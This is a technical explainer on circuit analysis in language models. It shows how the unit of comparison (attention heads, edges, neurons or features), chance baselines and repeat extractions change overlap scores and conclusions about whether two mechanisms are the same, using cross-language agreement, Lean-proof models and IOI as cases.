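# How the unit of analysis changes verdicts on whether two mechanisms in a language model are the same

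## What it means to ask whether two mechanisms are the same

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Much of the work on language models concerns narrow behaviours, and one of the simplest is subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. After the Spanish "Las llaves del armario", the same model should give "están" a higher probability than "está". The model has one set of weights for both languages, and it may handle agreement in them with one mechanism or two. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) investigated which it does in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google.

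Whether two mechanisms are the same matters in practice. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) study agreement in 29 languages. They point out that findings and interventions from one language may carry over to another if the two share circuitry, and may fail if they do not. Similar questions arise for two tasks, two prompt formats, or common and rare words. Each class of input being compared is a condition.

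Researchers usually extract a circuit for each condition, meaning a small part of the network that accounts for the behaviour, and compare the two. The verdict can depend on which kind of component they choose as the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of large components mostly coincided across six tasks, but those made of small components coincided only between closely related tasks.

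### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a communication channel that all the layers share at each token position. The stream starts as the token's vector. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

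Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones to set how much weight each position gets, then brings over a weighted mix of their value vectors. In the example sentence, one head or a chain of heads has to carry something about "keys" forward to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. In its plain form, a block multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation.

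A model's components are its attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison each have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

A computation graph represents these parts in a form that an algorithm can search. Its nodes are the parts, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. Because the stream accumulates everything written to it, an MLP block in layer 20 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote, and every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) have the researcher choose how finely to divide the model before the search starts. The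 nodes may be heads and MLP blocks, or separate query, key and value activations, or individual neurons, or separate copies of each part for each token position.

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph that accounts for a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call their version of this definition operational because the circuit a researcher finds depends on the graph, the method of selecting edges and the test of success.

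### Features and the networks that learn them

Neurons are awkward units because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that superposition causes this. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are active at once. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better as units. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

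Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to find the directions. A feature is a learned direction or unit meant to represent one concept. A dictionary is the full set of features from one auxiliary network. Three designs for these networks are common.

- Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to take in a vector of the model's activations and reproduce it through a hidden layer that is usually much wider than the vector. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues the training loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\alpha\|c\|_1$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $c$ the list of hidden activations. The second term penalises hidden activity, so each vector comes out as a weighted sum of a few learned directions.
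- A transcoder has the same kind of hidden layer and the same kind of penalty, but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to take in what an MLP block takes in and to predict what the block puts out. It imitates a step of the computation, where a sparse autoencoder describes the state at one point.
- In a cross-layer transcoder, the design of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. Training minimises the prediction error summed over all the layers, again with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

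These dictionaries are large, with 163,840 features in each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Transcoder features can be the nodes of a circuit that runs through the MLP blocks. Dunefsky and colleagues show that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one equals the earlier feature's current activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the trained weights. The graph then primarily describes the auxiliary networks, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that such a replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model.

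### How researchers extract a circuit

The basic technique is activation patching. It needs a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet", and a metric, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the internal activations, then runs it again on one prompt with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart from the other. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether that part of the model was necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If a later part of the model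 needs signals from two heads at once, corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. If the two heads are redundant, corrupting only one does nothing, but restoring either brings the behaviour back.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can find. "Keys" and "key" differ in number, so patching between them locates the parts that handle number but misses parts that do the same work in both runs, such as whatever makes the model predict a verb at all. Comparing English with Spanish therefore requires the two pairs of prompts to vary the same thing. This is hard to arrange for languages such as Chinese, which Gidi and colleagues include, because the verb does not change with its subject. The clean and corrupted prompts can then have the same correct continuation, which leaves no contrast between two verb forms to restore, so the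 researchers use a second metric that tracks only the logit of the target form.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value flowing along the edge with the value from the corrupted run. It then measures how far the output has moved from the full model's output, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit. Because the search is greedy, whether it keeps an edge can depend on which edges it has already removed, and both the threshold and the order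 of testing can affect the result. The search is also slow because it needs many forward passes, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes this as a limit on its use with larger models.

EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, estimates the effects of all those cuts at once. Plain edge attribution patching, its predecessor, scores the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as $(z'_u-z_u)^\top\nabla_v L$, where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$ and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. But the estimate is a straight-line extrapolation from the clean run. An important edge gets a score near zero if the loss is flat at that point, and a score that is too high if the effect levels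 off further along, as happens with the outlying edges that *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) examines. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points, five in their experiments, on the line between the corrupted and the clean input. They then select a set number of edges by the size of their scores and discard any node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. Li and Subramani apply the same method to nodes, keeping a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring components or neurons.

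### Overlap and faithfulness

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. For circuits $A$ and $B$ it is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number of parts in either. Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones 0; two circuits of ten heads each with five heads in common score 5/15, or a third. The parts can be nodes of any kind or edges, and overlap in the following sections always means this index.

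Faithfulness compares a single circuit with the model it came from. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but give every edge outside the circuit its value from a run on corrupted prompts. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the model should still do the task. They normalise the result as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted prompts. Other researchers fill the excluded edges with average activations or with zeros.

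Faithfulness and overlap do not determine each other. Two circuits can both be faithful but share few parts if the model has more than one route to the answer. They can also share nearly all their parts while only one is faithful, if the other lacks an edge that carries the signal.

### Four claims about sameness

Even if a researcher has a faithful circuit for English agreement and another for Spanish, calling them the same mechanism could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning doesn't necessarily support the others.

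In the most literal sense, two mechanisms are the same if they use the same parts of the model. This claim is about nodes, either components or neurons, so the overlap between two lists of nodes is direct evidence about it. The answer always depends on the size of the nodes. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so the mechanisms for English and Spanish could both depend on the same block without sharing any important neurons inside it.

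To claim that two mechanisms have the same wiring, one has to compare the edges between their parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two ways the same parts can be connected. In one, part A affects the output only through part B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching whole components gives the same results for both. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes what one part receives from another without changing what other parts receive from the same source. Shared wiring implies shared parts at the same level of detail, since every edge connects two parts, but the converse does not hold.

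Two mechanisms can also be the same in the sense that they represent the same variables. In the agreement case, the variable is the number of the subject, and the claim is that the model encodes singular and plural in the same way in both languages. The unit has to be a feature or some other direction in activation space, rather than a head or a block, because one head could write different information in English and in Spanish, and two heads could write the same information. Gidi and colleagues go beyond location by comparing how strongly the shared heads attend to the subject pronoun in different languages, which is evidence about where a head gets its information but not about how it encodes it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà test the encoding. They take the outputs of one head on English sentences, find the direction along which those outputs vary most, add or subtract that direction while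 the model processes Spanish sentences, and check whether the predicted verb changes number.

Finally, someone may mean that the model follows the same algorithm, with the same steps in the same order, whichever parts carry them out. One algorithm for agreement finds the grammatical subject, takes its number, carries it to the position before the verb and makes the matching verb forms more likely. A cruder one copies the number of the nearest noun. Both choose the right verb form after "The keys", but only the first does so after "The keys on the cabinet". No single unit is enough to identify an algorithm. The researcher needs features or directions to represent the variables, edges to show the order in which they depend on one another, and interventions to show that the model takes the proposed steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues come close to this with two tests. They run the circuit from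 one condition on the inputs of another, and they swap internal representations between conditions to see whether the computation still gives the right result. Success in both is good evidence that the circuits do the same job, but weaker evidence that they follow the same steps, since two procedures can agree on every prompt in a test set and differ elsewhere.

### Two conditions in one model, or two models

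All of this assumes that the two circuits come from one model. Head 7 of layer 13 is then the same object, with the same weights, whether the prompt is in English or Spanish, so a researcher can count shared parts by comparing their labels.

Layer and head numbers don't identify corresponding parts in different models. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà extend their study from Gemma 2B to its successor Gemma 2 2B, they have to pair head 7 of layer 13 in the first with head 3 of layer 19 in the second, based on what each head writes to the residual stream. The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that such counterparts exist generally, with analogous features and circuits recurring from model to model. Gidi and colleagues avoid the matching problem by computing the similarity between languages inside each model and then comparing the scores across models. The claims about variables and algorithms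 still make sense across models because they concern what a part does, but the claims about parts and wiring first need a rule for pairing the parts of one model with those of the other, and any overlap score would depend on that rule.

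## How the choice of unit changes an overlap score

An overlap score depends on what the researcher treats as a single part. The same two circuits in the same model can score 1 with one choice of unit and 0 with another.

Suppose a model has attention heads A and C in an early layer and heads B and D in a late one. In the first condition, B reads from A and D reads from C, so the circuit's edges are A→B and C→D. In the second condition, the late heads swap sources, so the edges are A→D and C→B. Both circuits contain all four heads, so the node overlap is 4/4, or 1. No edge occurs in both, so the edge overlap is 0/4, or 0. A researcher would therefore report one mechanism when comparing heads but two when comparing edges.

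The finer unit gave the lower score here, but it can also give the higher one. Take three MLP blocks, a, b and c, and two circuits made of their neurons, {a1, a2, a3, b1} and {a1, a2, a3, c1}. The circuits share three of five neurons and score 3/5. Replacing each neuron with its block turns them into {a, b} and {a, c}, which share one of three blocks and score 1/3. The score drops because the three shared neurons now count as one block, the same as each unshared neuron. The gap can be much wider. Suppose two circuits share 96 neurons in one block, and each has two more neurons that the other lacks, with all four of these in different blocks outside the shared one. The circuits score 0.96 on neurons and 0.2 on blocks.

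### What carries over from one unit to another

Coarse-graining replaces fine parts, such as neurons, with the larger parts that contain them, such as blocks. We call the resulting set of larger parts the coarse image of the fine circuit. Two guarantees hold whenever every fine part lies inside exactly one larger part.

- Identical fine circuits have identical coarse images, because the same neurons lie in the same blocks.
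- Disjoint coarse images imply disjoint fine circuits, because any shared neuron would put its block in both images.

Neither converse holds. The circuits {a1} and {a2} are a counterexample to both, because they have no neuron in common but have the same coarse image, {a}. So a block overlap of 1 is compatible with any neuron overlap, including 0. Scores strictly between 0 and 1 carry over only in a weak form. Circuits that share some neurons must share some blocks, and circuits that differ in their blocks must differ in their neurons, but the score at one level doesn't determine how much they share or differ at the other.

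The guarantees also apply only if the researcher extracts the fine circuit first and then groups its parts. Li and Subramani instead select components and neurons separately. A block might contain two neurons with strong but opposite effects. Both neurons could enter the neuron circuit while the block, whose net effect is close to zero, stays out of the component circuit. Grouping the neuron circuit's parts by block would then not produce the component circuit, and identical neuron circuits would no longer guarantee anything about separately extracted component circuits.

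Features break the guarantees more thoroughly because many of them do not lie inside any one component. Several heads in different layers can contribute to one feature of the residual stream, and a cross-layer transcoder feature can span many MLP blocks. If one head writes "the subject is plural" on English text and another writes it on Spanish text, both along the same direction, the two circuits share the feature but not the head. Both guarantees fail in this case, because disjoint sets of components have produced identical sets of features. Dictionaries of different sizes need not nest either, since a larger dictionary may divide one concept among several features.

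### The overlap expected by chance

Two circuits can overlap even if their mechanisms have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model has $N$ parts, one circuit contains a fraction $p$ of them and the other a fraction $q$. If the two selections are independent, about $pqN$ parts fall in both circuits and about $(p+q-pq)N$ in at least one. The overlap expected by chance is therefore roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

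With $p=q=0.1$ this is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the same expression for the overlap between the habitats of two species. They proved that it is the exact expected value if each part enters each set independently with a fixed probability, and if the overlap of two empty sets is defined as this value. Circuits usually have a fixed number of parts, which makes the formula only approximate. *Structure-informed functional connectivity driven by identifiable and state-specific control regions*, a neuroscience paper, gives the exact probabilities for two random sets of equal size. For two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024, these probabilities imply an expected overlap of 0.0052, compared with 0.0049 from the approximate formula.

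The chance level of an overlap score depends on the unit. Ecologists traditionally use 0.33, but *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* traces this figure to the assumption that each species occupies half of all sites, and the formula does give a third when $p=q=0.5$. Circuits are usually much sparser than that, and coarse-graining makes them denser. If two circuits each contain a random 1% of a model's neurons, their expected neuron overlap is about 0.005. If those neurons are grouped into blocks of 1,000, the probability that a circuit misses a given block is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000, so both circuits almost certainly touch every block. Their block overlap would then be 1, but this would not be evidence of a shared mechanism.

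Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting the coefficient's expected value from its observed value, and call the result the centred coefficient. It is positive when two sets share more than expected by chance and negative when they share less. They also calculate how much the coefficient varies when the sets are independent. By their formula, two circuits at 10% density would have a chance overlap of about 0.05 give or take 0.03 in a graph of 300 parts, and 0.05 give or take 0.001 in a graph of 300,000, which are roughly the numbers of components and neurons in the smaller models that Li and Subramani studied. An excess of 0.03 over chance would therefore be within ordinary variation for components, but about 30 times the typical variation for neurons.

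However, independent random selection is a weak baseline. Some parts of a model probably matter to almost any task, so circuits for unrelated tasks would share them. A score can far exceed this baseline just because both circuits use these general-purpose parts. A stricter baseline draws parts in proportion to their importance scores, or uses the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task.

### The overlap expected from a repeat extraction

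The Jaccard index can reach 1, but two runs of a noisy extraction method on the same mechanism will score lower. The realistic ceiling is the score between two circuits extracted from the same condition, using different prompt samples or random seeds. If two extractions for English agreement overlap by 0.60, a score of 0.58 between English and Spanish gives no reason to think that the model uses different mechanisms for the two languages. If the English extractions overlapped by 0.95, the same 0.58 would be good evidence of a difference. The ceiling is an average, so an individual score can exceed it by chance.

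In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how far the overlap score can fall below 1 when the model, task and extraction method stay the same. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on three tasks. For each model and task, they resampled the prompts with replacement to make 100 bootstrap samples, then extracted a circuit from each sample with EAP-IG. The mean edge overlap between pairs of these circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 when they used newly generated datasets instead, and 0.799 when they used paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrases did not cover subject-verb agreement.

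Resampling the same prompts disturbs a circuit more than rewording them does. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sample size, since a bootstrap sample behaves like a smaller dataset. On average, it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others. A condition therefore has different ceilings for different kinds of repeat. A fair repeat varies whatever also varies incidentally between the conditions being compared. If the English and Spanish circuits come from two separately generated sets of 500 prompts, the ceiling should come from two separately generated sets of 500 English prompts.

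Part of the instability comes from the selection step, which turns a continuous score for each edge into a yes or no, so an edge that ranks just inside the cutoff in one run may fall just outside it in the next. The scores also vary across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of cutting each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Changing the method's settings can matter more than changing the prompts. In one Llama model, some variants of the method produced circuits that overlapped by less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit for the same task. All the circuits in that comparison had listed sizes of 33 or less, so a few borderline edges could change the overlap score a lot.

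Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean bootstrap overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average, 0.561, is below that. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that a better extraction method can raise overlap somewhat. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the two inputs, while Wu and colleagues weight each step by how far the edge's activation moves in it. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, extracted a circuit from each, and computed the six pairwise overlaps. Across four models and three tasks, their method matched or beat EAP-IG on overlap, with comparable faithfulness. So at least some of the apparent variation in the mechanism is estimation error.

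Wu and colleagues also extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for every prompt in the agreement task. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. This may not conflict with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit and had no paraphrases for the agreement task. A researcher who compares English with Spanish should therefore keep templates matched. Otherwise, the score may reflect differences in sentence structure, which would also affect a comparison within English.

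A ceiling applies to only one unit. A head overlap of 0.9 and an edge overlap of 0.5 could both be as high as a repeat would give. In that case, the conditions are indistinguishable under either unit, despite the gap between the raw scores.

### Weights and ranks in place of sets

Set overlap counts every selected part equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide a stable core of important edges inside a changing periphery. One remedy is to weight the parts. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the sizes of part $i$'s effect in the two conditions, the weighted Jaccard index is

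$$J_w=\frac{\sum_i\min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

Suppose two circuits share one edge with an effect of 0.9, and each also has four unshared edges with effects of 0.02 each. Their ordinary overlap is 1/9, or 0.11, but their overlap weighted by effect is 0.9/1.06, or 0.85.

Merging neurons into blocks can never lower the weighted index if each block's weight is the sum of its neurons' weights. The smaller of two sums is at least the sum of the smaller terms, and the larger of two sums is at most the sum of the larger terms, so merging cannot decrease the numerator or increase the denominator. In the earlier example with blocks a, b and c, giving every neuron a weight of 1 keeps the score at 3/5 in both units. The unweighted score dropped to 1/3 only because it counted block a once, even though a held three shared neurons. This guarantee holds only for weights that add up in this way.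 Measured effects may not, because a block's effect can be smaller than the sum of its neurons' effects if some of them cancel.

Another remedy is to skip the selection step and compare the rankings of all the parts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a soft circuit as a function that assigns each edge $e$ a number,

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\right],$$

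where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that edge ablated, and $L$ is a measure of performance on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The number is the average change in performance from ablating the edge. Sun then ranks all edges in each condition and computes Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between the two rankings. Two soft circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if $\rho$ is at least $\alpha$. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between its subtasks exceeds a chosen value, and if that remains true for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

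Sun tested this on addition in Gemma 2 2B, whose graph has over 79,000 edges. Each of the 64 conditions fixes the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At $\alpha=0.6$ the conditions form about five families, such as problems with equally long operands and problems with a longer first operand. A two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which does not depend on $\alpha$, shows much the same groups. The families also correspond to differences in the model's accuracy, which changes by more than 20% in some cases when the lengths of the two operands are swapped, although the swap should make no difference to a system that adds properly.

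The number of mechanisms depends on the correlation cutoff $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.4$ all 64 conditions belong to one family, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 each condition becomes its own family. Most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79. Removing the cutoff on edges therefore still leaves an arbitrary cutoff on correlation. $\alpha$-equivalence is also not a true equivalence relation, because two soft circuits that each correlate at 0.6 with a third can have a correlation with each other as low as −0.28.

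Ranking every edge also makes the correlation depend mostly on the order of edges that do very little, since only a small fraction of 79,000 edges is likely to matter to any one addition problem. Rank-biased overlap, a measure from search-engine research, avoids this by averaging the fraction of edges the two lists share at every depth, with less weight further down the list. But neither measure determines which parts belong in the list. Sun notes that one could draw the computation graph with a single edge from input to output, or as a trace of the compiled machine code, and leaves open how this would affect stability. With a single edge, there is nothing to rank, and every condition trivially has the same circuit.

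### Lean proofs in dense and sparse models

Sheng and Fu ran into nearly all of these problems on one set of circuits in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026). They trained transformers to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. The model gets a list of hypotheses and a goal and must predict the next tactic, a command that advances the proof. Four of the nine tasks are atomic, such as proving "$p$ and $q$" from a proof of each. The other five combine such steps, as in "($p$ and $q$) or $r$". A program generates the problems, so Sheng and Fu know which steps each task requires. The program also uses random names and adds irrelevant hypotheses.

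The transformers have eight layers with 128 heads each, 1,024 heads in all, and about 416 million parameters. Some are dense, while in others training forces a fixed share of the weights to zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. The main comparison is between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, both after reinforcement learning. The two were trained separately, so heads with the same number need not correspond.

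Sheng and Fu compared the circuits by heads and by connections, or edges. For heads, they took the ten that the most selected connections pass through. For connections, they took the ten highest-scoring structural bundles. A bundle groups connections by layer, by the type of part at each end, and by whether each end also belongs to the circuits for the atomic tasks, so it is a coarser unit than an individual edge. On problems that both models solve, the overlap was 0.666 for heads and 0.163 for bundles. The early abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, as listed on Hugging Face, accordingly described the set of selected heads as stable and the edges as unstable.

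The revised paper shows that the stability of the heads came from a tie-breaking rule. Many heads had exactly the same count, and the code filled the remaining places in the top ten in order of head number. It used the same order for both models, so it picked the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. In a hypothetical case where 180 heads tie for first place in both models, taking the first ten by number gives an overlap of 1, while taking ten at random gives an expected overlap of just under 0.03.

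Sheng and Fu had compared 0.666 with a chance baseline, the overlap between random sets of heads, which averaged only 0.199. But they drew the random sets from the 31 heads that had appeared in at least one observed top ten. The tie rule had helped determine which heads those were, so the baseline could not reveal the problem. They had also compared models with the same sparsity but different random seeds, again using the fixed tie rule, and found head overlaps between 0.53 and 0.95. The tie rule probably explains much of that agreement too.

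Measures without ties confirm the low figure. In a pair of models from another training seed, Sheng and Fu intervened on all 1,024 heads one at a time and ranked them by the measured effect. The top ten heads in the dense and sparse models overlapped by 0.00585 on average, which is equivalent to one shared head in one of the nine tasks. A separate attribution method, which had no ties at the cutoff, gave the same value against a chance level of 0.00534. The original selection did favor influential heads. In the dense model, 31 of the 90 choices were among the 100 most influential heads for their task, as were 46 of 90 in the sparse model, where random choice would give about nine. This is evidence that the selected heads often mattered within their own model, but not that the two models relied on the same ones.

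Whether the dense and the 75% sparse model overlap in bundles more than chance would predict depends on the baseline. Random draws that give every candidate bundle the same probability overlap by 0.126 on average, and the observed overlap of 0.163 is modestly higher ($p=0.04$). Draws weighted by each model's own scores overlap by 0.155, which leaves no detectable excess over what the score distributions would produce ($p=0.32$). The weighted baseline is more demanding because it allows for the possibility that a few kinds of connection score highly in both models for general reasons. The margins over this baseline were wider at other sparsity levels. For the model with half its weights at zero, the observed overlap was 0.326 and the baseline was 0.186.

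Raw scores can also mislead when models differ in depth. Sheng and Fu compared dense and sparse models before reinforcement learning, at two depths. The bundle overlap was 0.137 with eight layers and 0.408 with four, while the chance levels were 0.139 and 0.395. Almost the whole rise occurs because the smaller model has fewer bundles to choose from, so it isn't evidence that shallow models share far more of their mechanism.

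They also repeated the extraction on a single model with a new random seed. The repeats overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, a respectable ceiling by the standard of Méloux and colleagues. Chance would give about 0.60 in the dense model but 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse one, presumably because there were barely more than ten bundles to choose from. The sparse model's ceiling is therefore so close to chance that a score between the two would mean little. Rank-biased overlap separated the repeats from chance better here, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 against about 0.40 for shuffled rankings, because order still carries information when two top-ten lists must contain nearly the same items. The 0.163 can't simply be compared with the ceiling, because the repeats used a different training seed and a somewhat different implementation from the main comparison.

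Sheng and Fu found that circuit size, measured as the fraction of nodes in the circuit, changed little when they split each head's single node for its query and key into two separate nodes. The fraction changed by at most 0.024 in their main experiment, and three groups of models, which differed in their training before reinforcement learning, kept the same order by circuit size. The order did depend on how much accuracy loss the pruning step allowed. At the strictest setting, the models trained on a full curriculum had the largest circuits, while at the other four settings, the models trained only on atomic tasks did. Equal circuit size is also a much weaker property than identity, since two circuits of the same size may have no part in common.

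In one comparison within a single model, Sheng and Fu tested the effect of removing nodes as well as measuring overlap. For each combined task, they took the nodes in its circuit that were absent from the circuits for its atomic steps and replaced their activations with averages. In the 75% sparse model after reinforcement learning, this lowered accuracy on all five combined tasks, in one case from 0.975 to 0.295, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 0.995 or above. In this model, comparing the sets of nodes therefore identified parts that were necessary for the combined task but not for the atomic tasks. In the dense model, however, removing almost 54,000 nodes in the same way for one task did not change its accuracy.

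They recommend that a study state which graph it reports, the extraction rule and pruning threshold, whether queries and keys are separate nodes, the level of comparison behind each claim, and any control experiments that limit the interpretation. Since the head overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028 on unchanged circuits, it seems sensible to also report the rule for breaking ties, as well as the chance level and the repeat-extraction score in the same unit as the overlap score.

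## Comparing attention heads and MLP blocks

When components are the unit of analysis, two mechanisms count as the same if the same attention heads and MLP blocks matter in both conditions, whatever they do there. Most of the evidence is about heads. Some researchers patch only heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs. A shared MLP block is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since unrelated tasks often depend on the same blocks.

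### Copying names and copying colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made an early case that different tasks can share attention heads. In one of their two tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John left the shop, John handed a key to" with "Mary". In the other, Colored Objects, the prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour. The tasks differ in vocabulary and syntax, but both require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it. GPT-2 Medium always prefers the right name in IOI. In Colored Objects it always names one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

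The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the output. They found the heads that most affect the logits directly, then the heads that most affect those heads, and so on. The IOI circuit, which earlier researchers had described in GPT-2 Small, has three steps.

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it.
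- Inhibition heads carry a signal against "John" to the final position.
- Mover heads at the final position attend to the names, avoid "John" because of that signal, and copy "Mary" to the output. A negative mover head also attends to "John" and lowers its logit directly.

On Colored Objects, the model uses largely the same heads to detect that "pencil" occurs twice and to copy a colour at the end, but in the middle step it relies on three content gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. The content gatherer heads carry the identity of the object being asked about to the final position, which steers the mover heads towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

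At a cutoff of the top 2% of heads, 32 heads belong to at least one circuit and 25 to both, which gives an overlap of 0.78. The seven unshared heads are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head in IOI, and the three content gatherer heads in Colored Objects. Random sets the same sizes as the two circuits, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would have an overlap of about 0.04.

Merullo and colleagues also give circuits for two less similar tasks, which serve as a stricter baseline. In Greater-Than, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In World Capitals, it must name a country's capital. They report the shared parts as a fraction of each new circuit, including its MLP blocks. But MLP blocks make up at least half of each new circuit, and none could have counted as shared because the search for the IOI and Colored Objects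 circuits covered only heads. Recomputing the figures from the published lists of components gives the following.

| Pair of tasks | Shared heads | Share of the smaller circuit, heads and MLP blocks | Share of the smaller circuit, heads only | Overlap, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Greater-Than | 3 | 3/18 (17%) | 3/9 (33%) | 0.09 |
| Colored Objects and Greater-Than | 4 | 4/18 (22%) | 4/9 (44%) | 0.12 |
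| IOI and World Capitals | 4 | 4/16 (25%) | 4/7 (57%) | 0.13 |
| IOI and Colored Objects | 25 | not applicable | 25/28 (89%) | 0.78 |

Leaving out the MLP blocks at least doubles the percentages for the less similar tasks, even though the model and its heads are unchanged. The last column puts all four pairs on the same scale, and IOI and Colored Objects are still far more alike than the other pairs, so heads that every task needs don't fully explain the 0.78. That figure depends on a cutoff that the researchers chose because it was the smallest that captured both circuits, and they say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

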